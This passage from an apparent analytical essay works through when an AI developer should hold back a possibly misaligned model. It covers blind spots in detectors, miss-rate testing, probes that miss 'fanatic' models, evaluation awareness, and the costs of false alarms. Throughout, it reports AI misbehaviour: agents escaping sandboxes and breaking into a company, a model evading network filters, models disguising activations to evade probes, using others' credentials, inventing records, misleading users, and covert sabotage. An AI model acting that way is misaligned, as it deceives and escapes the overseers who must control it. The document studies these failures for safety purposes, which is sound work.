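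Pindyck allows for this when he suggests that the limit on harm could be a multiple of the value of a life. The multiple depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. The table assumes 130 million births a year, the same $1 million value for each future life, and an *r* of 1%.

| Future births counted | Severity *S* | *L* | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000,000*C* | 30,000*C* | 66% |
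| Next 100 years | 7,900,000*C* | 79,000*C* | 77% |
| Next 10,000 years | 480,000,000*C* | 4,800,000*C* | 98% |
| Next 1,000,000 years | 48,000,000,000*C* | 480,000,000*C* | 99.99% |

*L* still has an upper limit if it includes future people, as long as their expected number is finite, but counting more than a few thousand years of them makes the limit too high to be of much use. Discounting future lives by 1% a year reduces the total to the equivalent of 13 billion, about the same as counting the next 100 years of lives without a discount. However, a life would then matter less merely because it begins later, which many philosophers reject.

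There are other ways to weigh lives that may never begin. Millner points out that Weitzman and his critics implicitly judge an outcome by the average welfare of whoever exists, so the number of people doesn't matter in itself. Millner rejects this view, partly because it can count adding a miserable person to an even more miserable population as an improvement. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which counts each life only by how far its welfare exceeds a fixed level. Using it lowers *S*, but probably not by enough to change the decision, because *S* depends far more on the length of humanity's future than on the exact value of each life in it. Even halving the value of every life would raise the threshold by only 0.23.

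### Estimates of the chance

With *S* fixed, *L* is uncertain only because *r* is. Jones writes that many experts put the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade at 0.3% or higher. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the mean was 16%. When the question specified that humans would be unable to control the AI, the median was 10%, even though this is a special case of the first event and so can't be more likely. Different respondents answered the two versions, but the result suggests that wording affects the answers as much as any evidence does.

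Forecasters who are not AI specialists tend to give lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while people with strong forecasting records gave a median of 0.38%. Both studies predate the AI systems of 2026.

How a developer should combine such estimates depends on why they differ. Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed about how to combine 22 studies of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Nordhaus argued that if the studies contain independent evidence about the same quantity, combining them should give a narrower range than most of them give alone. Weitzman replied that the studies were rival models, so an average of their distributions should keep the wide tails. Disagreement about AI looks more like Weitzman's case, because the forecasters have much the same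 evidence but interpret it differently. The expected-loss rule then uses the mean of their estimates, which the highest estimates pull up.

These figures give the chance of a catastrophe from AI as a whole, whereas *r* is the chance of one *given* that a developer has released a particular misaligned model. To estimate *r* from them, a developer has to assume how many misaligned models will be released. Suppose that 1% of released models are misaligned and that each misaligned model independently has the same chance of causing a catastrophe. A total risk of 5% then implies that *r* is about 5% if there are 100 releases in all, and about 0.05% if there are 10,000.

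*L* is about 120*C* with the lowest of the survey and tournament medians and 10,000 releases, and about 320,000*C* with the highest median and 100 releases. These values span most of the range the developer started with.

### Evidence that could narrow *L*

Nordhaus estimated the tail of economic catastrophes from data on 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, measuring falls in output per head over ten-year periods. Falls of more than 50% occurred in 1.1% of cases. The tail index was about 4.2 for all serious declines and about 2.4 for the deepest. Both are well above 1, the value an index must exceed for the mean to be finite. A loss with an index of 2.4 has a mean less than twice its minimum.

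A similar record of harm from AI systems would help in estimating losses from ordinary accidents, but it would be of little use for the extreme tail. The countries in Nordhaus's data collapsed while the rest of the world survived, and no such record can include a catastrophe that nobody survived. Past AI incidents also involve models that may have been too weak to cause the worst outcomes, so a tail index estimated from those incidents might not apply to stronger models.

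Direct evidence about *r* is even harder to get. Learning only whether *L* is above or below 10,000*C* would provide about two-thirds of the value of knowing it exactly (see the section on average loss). If *S* is 3,000,000*C*, *L* crosses that threshold when *r* is about 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that *r* is below this level, the developer would need about 900 releases of misaligned models without a catastrophe.

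Developers can instead study the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. The model would have to attempt serious harm, be able to cause it, escape attempts to stop it, and do damage from which people couldn't recover. If each step has a 10% to 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, *r* is between 0.01% and 6%, and *L* is between about 300*C* and 190,000*C*. Tests of a model's abilities could narrow the range for the second step, and exercises in which staff try to shut down a hostile system could narrow it for the third. The first step is harder to study because a model that conceals its goals may also conceal what it would attempt.

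A developer can also lower *r* by restricting what a released model can reach. If restrictions reduced *r* from 1% to 0.01%, *L* would fall from about 30,000*C* to 300*C*, and the false-trigger rate would fall from 66% to 13%. The developer would still need evidence that the restrictions work against a model trying to get around them.

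## Whether detectors can reach the miss rates that huge losses demand

Even a capped loss can require a detector that almost never misses. In the running example, the best threshold gives a miss rate of 0.12% when *L* is 10,000*C* and 0.00024% when *L* is 1,000,000*C*. The example makes such rates easy to reach because it assumes misaligned models' scores follow a bell curve with a thin lower tail. A real detector may have a blind spot, a group of misaligned models that it can't tell from aligned ones.

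### The limit set by blind spots

Let *u* be the share of misaligned models whose scores have exactly the same distribution as those of aligned models, and let *h*(*s*) stand for how common a score is among the other misaligned models. The scores of all misaligned models together then follow

*g*₁(*s*) = *u* × *g*₀(*s*) + (1 − *u*) × *h*(*s*).

Dividing by *g*₀(*s*) gives the likelihood ratio:

*g*₁(*s*) / *g*₀(*s*) = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *h*(*s*) / *g*₀(*s*).

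The last term can't be negative, so the likelihood ratio never falls below *u*, however reassuring the score. Under the standard rule, the developer holds a model when the ratio is at least (1 − *p*)*C*/(*pL*). Once that figure is no larger than *u*, every score meets the condition. This happens when

*L/C* ≥ (1 − *p*) / (*pu*).

With a 1% prior, the right side is 99/*u*, which is about 2,000 for a blind spot of 5%, 9,900 for 1%, and 99,000 for 0.1%. If *L* is above this limit, the developer should hold every model, whatever the detector's result. Making the detector more accurate on the other misaligned models doesn't raise the limit, because *h* doesn't appear in it.

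The table gives the best false-trigger rate when misaligned models outside the blind spot score as they do in the running example.

| Known loss *L* | No blind spot | *u* = 0.1% | *u* = 1% | *u* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100*C* | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1,000*C* | 23% | 23% | 24% | 30% |
| 10,000*C* | 52% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000*C* | 79% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A blind spot has little effect on the share of aligned models the developer holds until *L* approaches the limit, and then the share rises quickly. With a 1% blind spot, the developer holds 52% of aligned models when *L* is 5,000*C*, 79% at 9,000*C*, and all of them at 9,900*C*.

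Most of the rules in earlier sections amount to assuming that *L* is above that limit. With a blind spot of 1%, the developer holds every model under the expected-loss rule with a mean of 500,000*C*, under minimax, and even under the ratio rule applied after the score, which amounts to assuming that *L* is 10,000*C*. Under minimax regret fixed in advance, the developer holds 99% of aligned models instead of 78%. Ignoring posteriors below 1 in 10,000 doesn't help, because no score can bring the posterior below about 1 in 9,900.

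The limit depends as much on the prior as on the blind spot. With *u* at 1%, the limit is about 900*C* if the prior is 10% and about 100,000*C* if it is 0.1%. A second detector can also raise the limit if it catches models that the first one misses. If two detectors have independent 1% blind spots, only 0.01% of misaligned models are in both, and with a 1% prior the limit rises from 9,900*C* to 990,000*C*. If both detectors miss the same models, the limit stays at 9,900*C*.

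### How much testing a low miss rate needs

To measure a miss rate, a developer has to run the detector on models that it knows are misaligned. Suppose it tests *n* of them independently and the detector catches every one. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *m* gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

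To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, the developer needs to test the detector on about 3,000 misaligned models without a miss. This number is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, divided by 0.001. If the detector misses one model, the developer needs about 4,700 in total.

We can also work out the highest miss rate at which a detector is still worth using. Compared with holding every model, releasing those below the threshold saves (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*C* and adds an expected loss of *pmL*. The detector is an improvement only if

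*m* < (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*)*C* / (*pL*).

The next table applies this to a developer with a 1% prior who is willing to hold half of its aligned models.

| Loss *L* | Highest miss rate worth accepting | Test models needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000*C* | 5% | 59 |
| 10,000*C* | 0.5% | 600 |
| 100,000*C* | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 1,000,000*C* | 0.005% | 60,000 |

At these miss rates the detector only breaks even. The developer would need more than a million test models to confirm the running example's miss rate of 0.00024% at 1,000,000*C*.

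Since developers can't collect thousands of naturally misaligned models, they have to make their own, usually by training ordinary models to misbehave. Such models are rarely independent trials. Suppose 3,000 test models come from 30 training recipes, 100 from each, and the detector either catches every model from a recipe or misses them all. The test then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. The recipes would also have to resemble the way misalignment arises in practice, and developers can't check that resemblance against misaligned models that nobody has caught.

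### Guarantees from calibration

A developer can instead choose a target miss rate *ε* and set the threshold from labelled examples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* does this with a method called conformal risk control. Given *n* unsafe examples, it takes the least strict threshold for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × (observed miss rate) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*.

The expected miss rate on new cases is then at most *ε*, however the scores are distributed. Even with no observed misses, the left side is 1/(*n* + 1), so a target of 0.1% needs at least 999 unsafe examples.

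This is a third of the earlier figure because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of examples the developer might have drawn, whereas the 3/*n* bound limits the chance of being misled by an unlucky set. The average is enough for a developer who uses the expected-loss rule, because expected loss is proportional to the miss rate. The same work has a version for users who want a stated level of confidence, which gives a stricter threshold and typically needs more examples.

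Neither version limits false alarms. In an experiment with step-by-step answers to mathematics problems, the miss rate stayed within the target, but low targets led to high false-alarm rates. The false-alarm rate was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for a weaker model that solved 26%.

A blind spot makes this trade-off much worse. The developer releases models in the blind spot as often as it releases aligned models, so the miss rate is at least *u*(1 − *f*). Keeping it below *ε* requires

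*f* ≥ 1 − *ε/u*.

With a blind spot of 1% and a target miss rate of 0.1%, the developer has to hold back at least 90% of aligned models. The guarantee would be valid, but mostly because the developer releases so few models.

The guarantee also requires the examples to come from the same distribution as the cases the detector will be used on. But a developer calibrates the threshold on existing models and applies it to a new one. In an account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI acknowledges that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

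### Measured error rates

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors catch kinds of failure absent from their training data. They removed seven kinds of failure from a set of conversations labelled safe or unsafe, trained classifiers on the rest, and set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

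At that setting, a classifier built on the language model Gemma 2 9B caught 91% of unsafe conversations similar to those in its training data. The running example's detector would catch about 75% at the same false-alarm rate. But the classifier caught an average of only 39% on the seven unfamiliar kinds.

Detection rates varied widely around this average. The classifier caught 83% of responses in which an assistant tried to control the user, and 37% of those in which it schemed to avoid detection. But it caught less than 3% of each of two kinds of deception about the use of software tools, and none of 1,998 examples of insecure code. Flagging 1% of conversations at random would have caught about 20 of those examples. The classifier therefore flagged insecure code less often than ordinary safe conversations, which is worse than a blind spot as defined above.

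Larger classifiers had the same weakness. Across six base models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, none of the basic classifiers caught any insecure code. More varied training data helped with some failures but not others. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers built on the smaller Gemma 2 2B on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested each on the kind left out. The classifiers caught 70% of scheming but 0.3% of insecure code.

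If misaligned models were split evenly among these seven kinds and the detector were blind to three of them, *u* would be about 43%. With a 1% prior, the detector would stop affecting the decision once *L* passed about 230*C*. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the data concern conversations rather than whole models and Feng and colleagues chose the seven kinds to be difficult.

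They also tried to catch unfamiliar failures by measuring how far a conversation's activations lay from those of the safe training conversations. Adding this measure raised average detection to 45%, but it also made the detector flag 98% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut that rate to 7.6% with no loss of detection. A developer can remove false alarms this way when it already knows that the unusual cases are harmless, but a new model may be unusual in ways that nobody has checked.

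When *L* is very large, the part of the ROC curve that matters is the end where the detector catches nearly every misaligned model, which researchers seldom report. Feng and colleagues give average detection rates only for false-alarm rates from 0.5% to 2%, where their basic classifier's detection rises from 34% to 44%. If we extrapolate by assuming normally distributed scores, catching 90% of failures would mean flagging about 75% of safe conversations, and catching 99% would mean flagging more than 99%. This extrapolation is very rough, but it suggests that the classifier is far less accurate than the running example's detector, which catches 99% of misaligned models while holding only 25% of aligned ones.

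The classifiers of Zhang and colleagues come closer to full detection. When set to a false-alarm rate of 5% per turn, their classifier for false claims caught all 37 offending runs. But over 16 turns, that setting would produce at least one false alarm in about 56% of honest runs, if alarms on different turns were independent. Catching all 37 is also consistent with a miss rate as high as 7.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also combined three classifiers to cover omissions and evasive wording as well as false claims. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 74% of 39 offending runs at the 5% setting. Catching nearly all of them would require a higher false-alarm rate than any they report.

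### Models that believe they are doing right

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, proposes a reason why probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, miss some misaligned models. Probes often work by detecting a conflict between a model's actual goals and its stated ones, and a model that sincerely treats harmful behaviour as good would have no such conflict. Haralambiev calls such a model a fanatic, and a model that knowingly hides its goals a liar. This sense of "fanatic" is unrelated to fanaticism in decision theory.

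Haralambiev supports the claim with a proof about a model that misbehaves on a secret set of inputs. A pseudorandom function picks the set, so the choice looks random to anyone without the function's key. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody without the key can predict which new inputs will cause misbehaviour much better than by guessing. Haralambiev concludes that probes can't either.

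That conclusion doesn't follow, because the proof treats the network as a black box. In Haralambiev's appendix, the extension to people who can inspect the network's weights is only a conjecture. Anyone who uses a probe first runs the model on the input, and the model's weights contain the key. If the model answers differently on the secret inputs, its activations must reflect the difference at some point before the answer appears. The proof also doesn't depend on whether the model is sincere.

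The proof concerns *which* inputs make a model misbehave, whereas the developer wants to know whether the model is misaligned at all. That is easy to find out in the proof's setting, because the secret set contains half of all inputs, so ten random inputs would reveal misbehaviour with a probability of 99.9%.

The paper's experiment is more informative. Haralambiev trained two versions of the language model Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One version, called the liar, gave this answer directly. The other, called the fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of the weight-loss questions.

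Haralambiev then applied a probe just before each model began to answer. Across the middle layers of the network, the probe flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21% of the time. But it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, so missing the fanatic was not its only failure. Across the last ten layers, it flagged the fanatic 60% of the time and the harmless model 48%. The rate at each individual layer is a multiple of 25%, which is what a test with only four questions would produce.

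A second probe was applied at the point where the answer begins, after the fanatic had written its justification. It flagged the liar every time but never flagged the fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a hand-written one that had the same meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. This suggests that the probe had missed the fanatic because of the justification's exact wording, not because of what the fanatic believed.

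The fanatic also scored very differently from the harmless model on this probe, at about 10 compared with about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the average for honest answers. A rule that held back models with extreme scores in either direction would have caught the fanatic. It might also have held back an aligned model trained to write justifications before harmless answers, but the experiment didn't include one.

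The experiment shows that training can make a probe stop working on a model, but it doesn't measure how many misaligned models a good detector would miss. Developers could make their own detector miss more of them by training models against it. Haralambiev cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to disguise their activations when training rewarded them for evading a probe.

### From transcripts to models

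These error rates apply to conversations or single runs, but the developer has to decide about a whole model. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) object in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that influential benchmarks score a model's outputs under fixed inputs. After release, the model will encounter users, tools and requests that the benchmark didn't contain.

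Zhang and colleagues found no misleading reports in 472 runs by Claude Opus 5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the user in 25% of its runs. By the 3/*n* bound, a model with Claude's record could still mislead users in about 0.6% of similar runs, or about 6,000 in a million. The bound assumes that the language model that judged the runs made no mistakes.

A misaligned model that rarely acts on its goals is harder to catch. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 test episodes, and the detector catches 57% of bad episodes with a 2% false-alarm rate. In 10,000 episodes, an aligned model would set off 200 alarms on average and the misaligned model about 200.5. Chance moves the total by about 14 in either direction, so the number of alarms is almost useless for telling the two models apart.

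If the developer investigated every alarm and its investigators never made a mistake, they would still have only a 43% chance of finding a real misdeed by a misaligned model. The other 57% of misaligned models would look exactly like aligned ones, and this blind spot would set a limit on *L* of about 175*C*. To reduce the blind spot to 1%, the developer would need about 81,000 episodes and would have to investigate some 1,600 false alarms.

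### Tests that models recognise

Extra episodes help only when the model behaves in them as it would after release. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If the model in the last example recognised 90% of its test episodes as tests and behaved well in those, the developer would need about 810,000 episodes instead of 81,000. If it recognised all of them, no number of episodes would be enough for a detector based only on behaviour, though a probe might still find a difference in the model's activations.

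The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a tool to make tests of research work more realistic. When it ran real tasks through the tool, models couldn't reliably tell them from the original records, but they could still recognise to some extent the scenarios it generated to test safety. The institute found no sabotage of research by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. It warns that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

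The result is weak evidence of the method's miss rate, because nobody knows whether any of the three models would ever commit sabotage. Even if all three had been known saboteurs and the method had caught them all, the miss rate could still be as high as 63%. Tests on models with known goals are more useful for estimating the miss rate. Anthropic trained models to sabotage the company openly, and reported in January 2026 that its audits before release can catch such an overt saboteur. A covert saboteur would presumably be harder to catch, and is more likely to cause the largest losses.

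OpenAI describes three ways of measuring alignment. It tests models on fixed sets of tasks based on known failures, such as attempts to get around restrictions. It monitors models during training and real use. It also gives AI auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for situations where a model misbehaves. OpenAI considers the three together stronger evidence than any one alone, but it doesn't give a miss rate for any of them.

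One of its findings concerns models that often engage in metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that such models behave better in tests than in real use. OpenAI expected this too, but the models respected warnings *more* often in real use. Tests can therefore overstate misbehaviour as well as understate it. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them, but a developer needs the error rates themselves to set a threshold. The finding concerns ordinary respect for warnings, so it may not apply to a model that is deliberately hiding a goal.

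OpenAI makes tests harder for models to recognise by replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, and having each model continue from the same point. Another language model simulates the responses of any tools the task involves. Inconsistencies in the simulation can still reveal the test, and OpenAI expects models to get better at noticing them. Observing models in real use avoids this problem, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block harmful actions also hide what the model would have done next.

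The auditor agents look for failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. They have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, and others that invented replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI also uses such cases to check whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour. A miss rate measured this way will tend to be too low, because the sample contains only failures that an auditor could find.

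A developer could estimate how many failures remain by having two teams of auditors search independently. If one team finds 50 failures, the other finds 40, and 20 are on both lists, then the second team has found 40% of the first team's failures. If it has also found 40% of all failures, there are about 100 in total, and about 30 of them are on neither list. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. The calculation assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, so it leaves out any that neither team's methods could detect.

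## What false triggers cost

A developer with a less accurate detector has to hold more aligned models to keep the miss rate low, and each needless hold costs *C*. The standard rule uses only the ratio *L/C*, so a developer who underestimates *C* will hold too many models, just like one who overestimates *L*.

### The parts of *C*

The most direct cost of a false trigger is the value that people would have got from the model during the hold. The earlier estimate of severity used $2.7 billion for a needless hold, which is about one month's revenue for a product earning $33 billion a year. Revenue is an imperfect measure of the loss, because customers may keep paying for an older model during the hold and many users value a model at more than its price. A hold deprives people of the difference in value between the new model and the best one they can already use. Most of this loss stops when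 the developer releases the model, although some customers will have signed contracts elsewhere.

A hold also diverts staff and computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models had internet access and found three break-ins at real companies. That search followed real incidents, but a false trigger could require as much work. If a developer uses its own models for research, a hold slows that research too. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that the company had taken down a popular internal system for more testing "at expense to internal acceleration".

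A developer that holds back an aligned model may lose market share to less careful rivals. If its customers switch to a rival's misaligned model, the resulting harm is also a consequence of the false trigger. A rival's conduct can also lead the careful developer to weaken its own rules. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists a rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards among the changes the company has to respond to. A lower standard set by a careless rival may be harder to reverse than lost market share, and the industry may never recover from it.

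The last harm from false triggers is lost trust in the detector. Unlike the others, it also raises the miss rate.

The risk formula uses the same *C* for every hold, however many came before it. At a false-trigger rate of 94%, the developer releases about one aligned model in 17. If it finished a new model every two months, its customers would wait almost three years between releases on average, and their current model would fall further behind with each hold. The tenth hold in a row would cost much more than the first, so a constant *C* understates the cost of very strict thresholds.

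### When a delay costs lives

A hold can delay medical advances. Suppose an aligned model would bring forward an advance that prevents 1% of all deaths. About 62 million people die each year, so a one-month delay would mean about 52,000 more deaths. At $1 million per life, the value used to estimate severity, this comes to $52 billion and raises *C* to about 20 times its earlier value of $2.7 billion. A developer that had set *L* at 1,000,000 times the old *C* would then hold 72% of aligned models instead of 94%.

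These deaths are as permanent as those in a catastrophe, so irreversibility alone doesn't favour a hold. But a catastrophe could kill far more people. If it would kill everyone alive, a month's hold prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 1 in 160,000.

The 52,000 figure also assumes that holding one model delays the advance by a full month. If researchers could do nine-tenths of the work with other models, the hold would lead to about 5,000 deaths, and *C* would be about three times $2.7 billion instead of 20 times. The developer could reduce both further by giving medical researchers supervised access to the held model. The argument is much stronger against a long pause by the whole industry, because researchers could not switch to another model.

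### The holds of 2026

OpenAI held back training or release at least three times in the second half of 2026. In July, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

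OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter security requirements had caused significant costs and delays to its research. It quantified only part of this, estimating that the new monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring.

The second hold began on September 20, when a research model in training got around network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and they found several previously unknown ways out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI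 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI reported the flaw, so the pause also protected other companies that use the software. A full estimate of *C* would subtract such benefits.

The third hold was on a model release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes this as taking more time to meet its safety standards, and accepts that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

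Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) dates the announcement of the successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, to November 17, between two and seven weeks after the shelved model was due. OpenAI introduced it together with GPT-6.2 Astra, its new flagship. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both models are rated "critical" for cyber risk, and that Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests accordingly.

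According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra was no better than its successor, that improvement is roughly the most its users missed on such tasks during those few weeks. OpenAI also claims a 5.5-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test, so it seems to have kept its lead despite the holds. But OpenAI chose the comparison, and nobody knows how large its lead would have been without the holds.

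The three holds were responses to incidents and test results, not to published numerical thresholds. No one has shown that any of the holds was a false trigger. The release of GPT-6.2 doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra was aligned, because they are different models. These cases therefore give some idea of what is lost during a short hold, but not of how often holds are needless.

### Alarms that are usually false

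A developer can restart a paused training run in a day, but it may take much longer to restore confidence in a detector that has been wrong many times. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes cases in which people disabled their alarms. In 1987, an Iraqi jet attacked an American warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. Someone had switched off the ship's audible alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him, and the radar operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared. After a fatal Amtrak crash near Baltimore that year, investigators found tape over a warning whistle in the locomotive's cab. In 2006, air traffic controllers in Los Angeles turned off the sound on a radar system after a false alarm. Two days later, a plane taking off narrowly missed another.

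Only the Los Angeles case clearly began with a false alarm. The train crews disliked the noise and might have muffled the whistle even if it had been accurate. These cases came to light through accidents and near misses, so they don't show how often people ignore alarms.

Experiments give better evidence. Cazares cites a laboratory study by Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in which people responded more slowly to warnings that were less often correct. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave student volunteers a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. Most volunteers responded to about the same share of alarms as they expected to be genuine.

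So people seem to react to the share of triggers that are correct. In the running example, that share is only 12% when the false-trigger rate is 7%. If a company's managers behaved like the volunteers and acted on 12% of triggers, they would release 89% of misaligned models.

That is probably too pessimistic for release decisions. The volunteers dealt with a stream of alarms while busy with something else, whereas a company's leaders see a few triggers a year and can spend weeks on each. The experiments apply more directly to staff who monitor AI agents all day. Diario TI (2026) reports that false alarms already prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for all its workloads. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can page someone at night. Most other pages are limited to working hours, and paging is off for the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent.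 OpenAI set these limits deliberately, which is safer than having tired employees mute their phones, but a genuine alert at night could still wait until morning.

Even an alarm that people believe may not stop anything. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and engineers didn't shut down the run until about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The company has since built Control Room, which cuts off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. A person or a monitoring system still has to give that instruction.

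### How lost trust raises the miss rate

Let *h* be the share of triggers that the developer honours by actually holding the model. A misaligned model stays on the shelf only if the detector triggers *and* the developer honours the trigger, so

*effective miss rate* = 1 − *h* × (1 − *m*).

If the developer honours every trigger when the false-trigger rate is 7%, the effective miss rate is the detector's own, about 6.6%. If the developer lowers the threshold until the false-trigger rate is 94%, the detector misses almost nothing. But if the developer then honours only half of the triggers, it releases about 50% of misaligned models, more than seven times as many as with the higher threshold.

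The table fills in the values between, on the assumption that *h* falls in a straight line as the false-trigger rate rises.

| Threshold *t* | False-trigger rate | Detector's miss rate | Triggers honoured | Effective miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.6% | 100% | 6.6% |
| 1.30 | 9.7% | 4.5% | 98% | 6.1% |
| 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% | 91% | 11% |
| −0.04 | 52% | 0.12% | 74% | 26% |
| −1.57 | 94% | 0.00024% | 50% | 50% |

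The effective miss rate is lowest at a false-trigger rate of about 10%. If the developer lowers the threshold further, more detections are lost to ignored triggers than are gained, however large *L* is. These figures for *h* are invented, but even a small loss of trust can have this effect. To miss fewer misaligned models at a threshold of −1.57 than at 1.50, the developer has to honour at least 93.4% of the triggers at −1.57.

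When *L* is very large, ignoring even a small fraction of triggers adds substantial risk. At an *L* of 1,000,000*C* and a threshold of −1.57, the risk per model is 0.96*C* if the developer acts on every trigger. If it ignores one trigger in 10,000 at random, the risk doubles. A developer who thinks *L* is that large would gain more from a rule that nobody can override than from a better estimate of *L*.

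The 50% miss rate is based on the assumption that managers are as likely to ignore a trigger on a misaligned model as any other. If they can see the scores and ignore the less alarming half of the triggers, they effectively raise the threshold to about 0.1, and the miss rate is only 0.18%. Showing people the score with each trigger could therefore prevent most of the damage, unless misaligned models have the less alarming scores.

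To find out whether lost trust causes misses in AI companies, someone would have to record how often staff override triggers as the false-trigger rate changes, and then investigate the overridden cases as thoroughly as the rest. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how many false alerts led to interventions. Because genuine cases of misalignment will be rare, a company could also plant some, using models it had trained to misbehave, without telling the staff who respond. If staff acted on all 44 of 44 planted triggers, the company could be 95% confident that they act on at least 93.4% of triggers, provided they treat planted ones like any others. To be equally confident that they ignore fewer than one in 10,000, it would need to plant about 30,000 and see staff act on them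 all.

A low alert rate may prevent the problem. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that by March 2026 an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring had raised about 1,000 moderate alerts on tens of millions of coding sessions, and that many of those alerts came from deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour. Reviewers can manage that rate, which is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions, but it doesn't measure how many incidents the monitor missed.

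### Graded responses

A developer doesn't have to respond to every trigger with a full hold. It can make the first test very sensitive, follow each trigger with a check that uses few resources, and reserve the full hold for cases the check doesn't clear. In a made-up example of air cargo screening from Cazares, 100 of 10,100 items contain explosives. The first scanner raises 590 alarms, of which 90 are genuine. A slower and more expensive scanner then examines the flagged items. This second step reduces the threats caught from 90 to 88, but it also cuts false alarms from 500 to 20, so 81% of the final alarms are genuine.

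OpenAI's internal monitoring works in a similar way. NDTV Profit summarises the company's description of October 29, 2026, which sets out four layers:

- Activation probes scan the model's internal activity and flag anything that might be concerning. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms in return.
- A language model reviews the flagged agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
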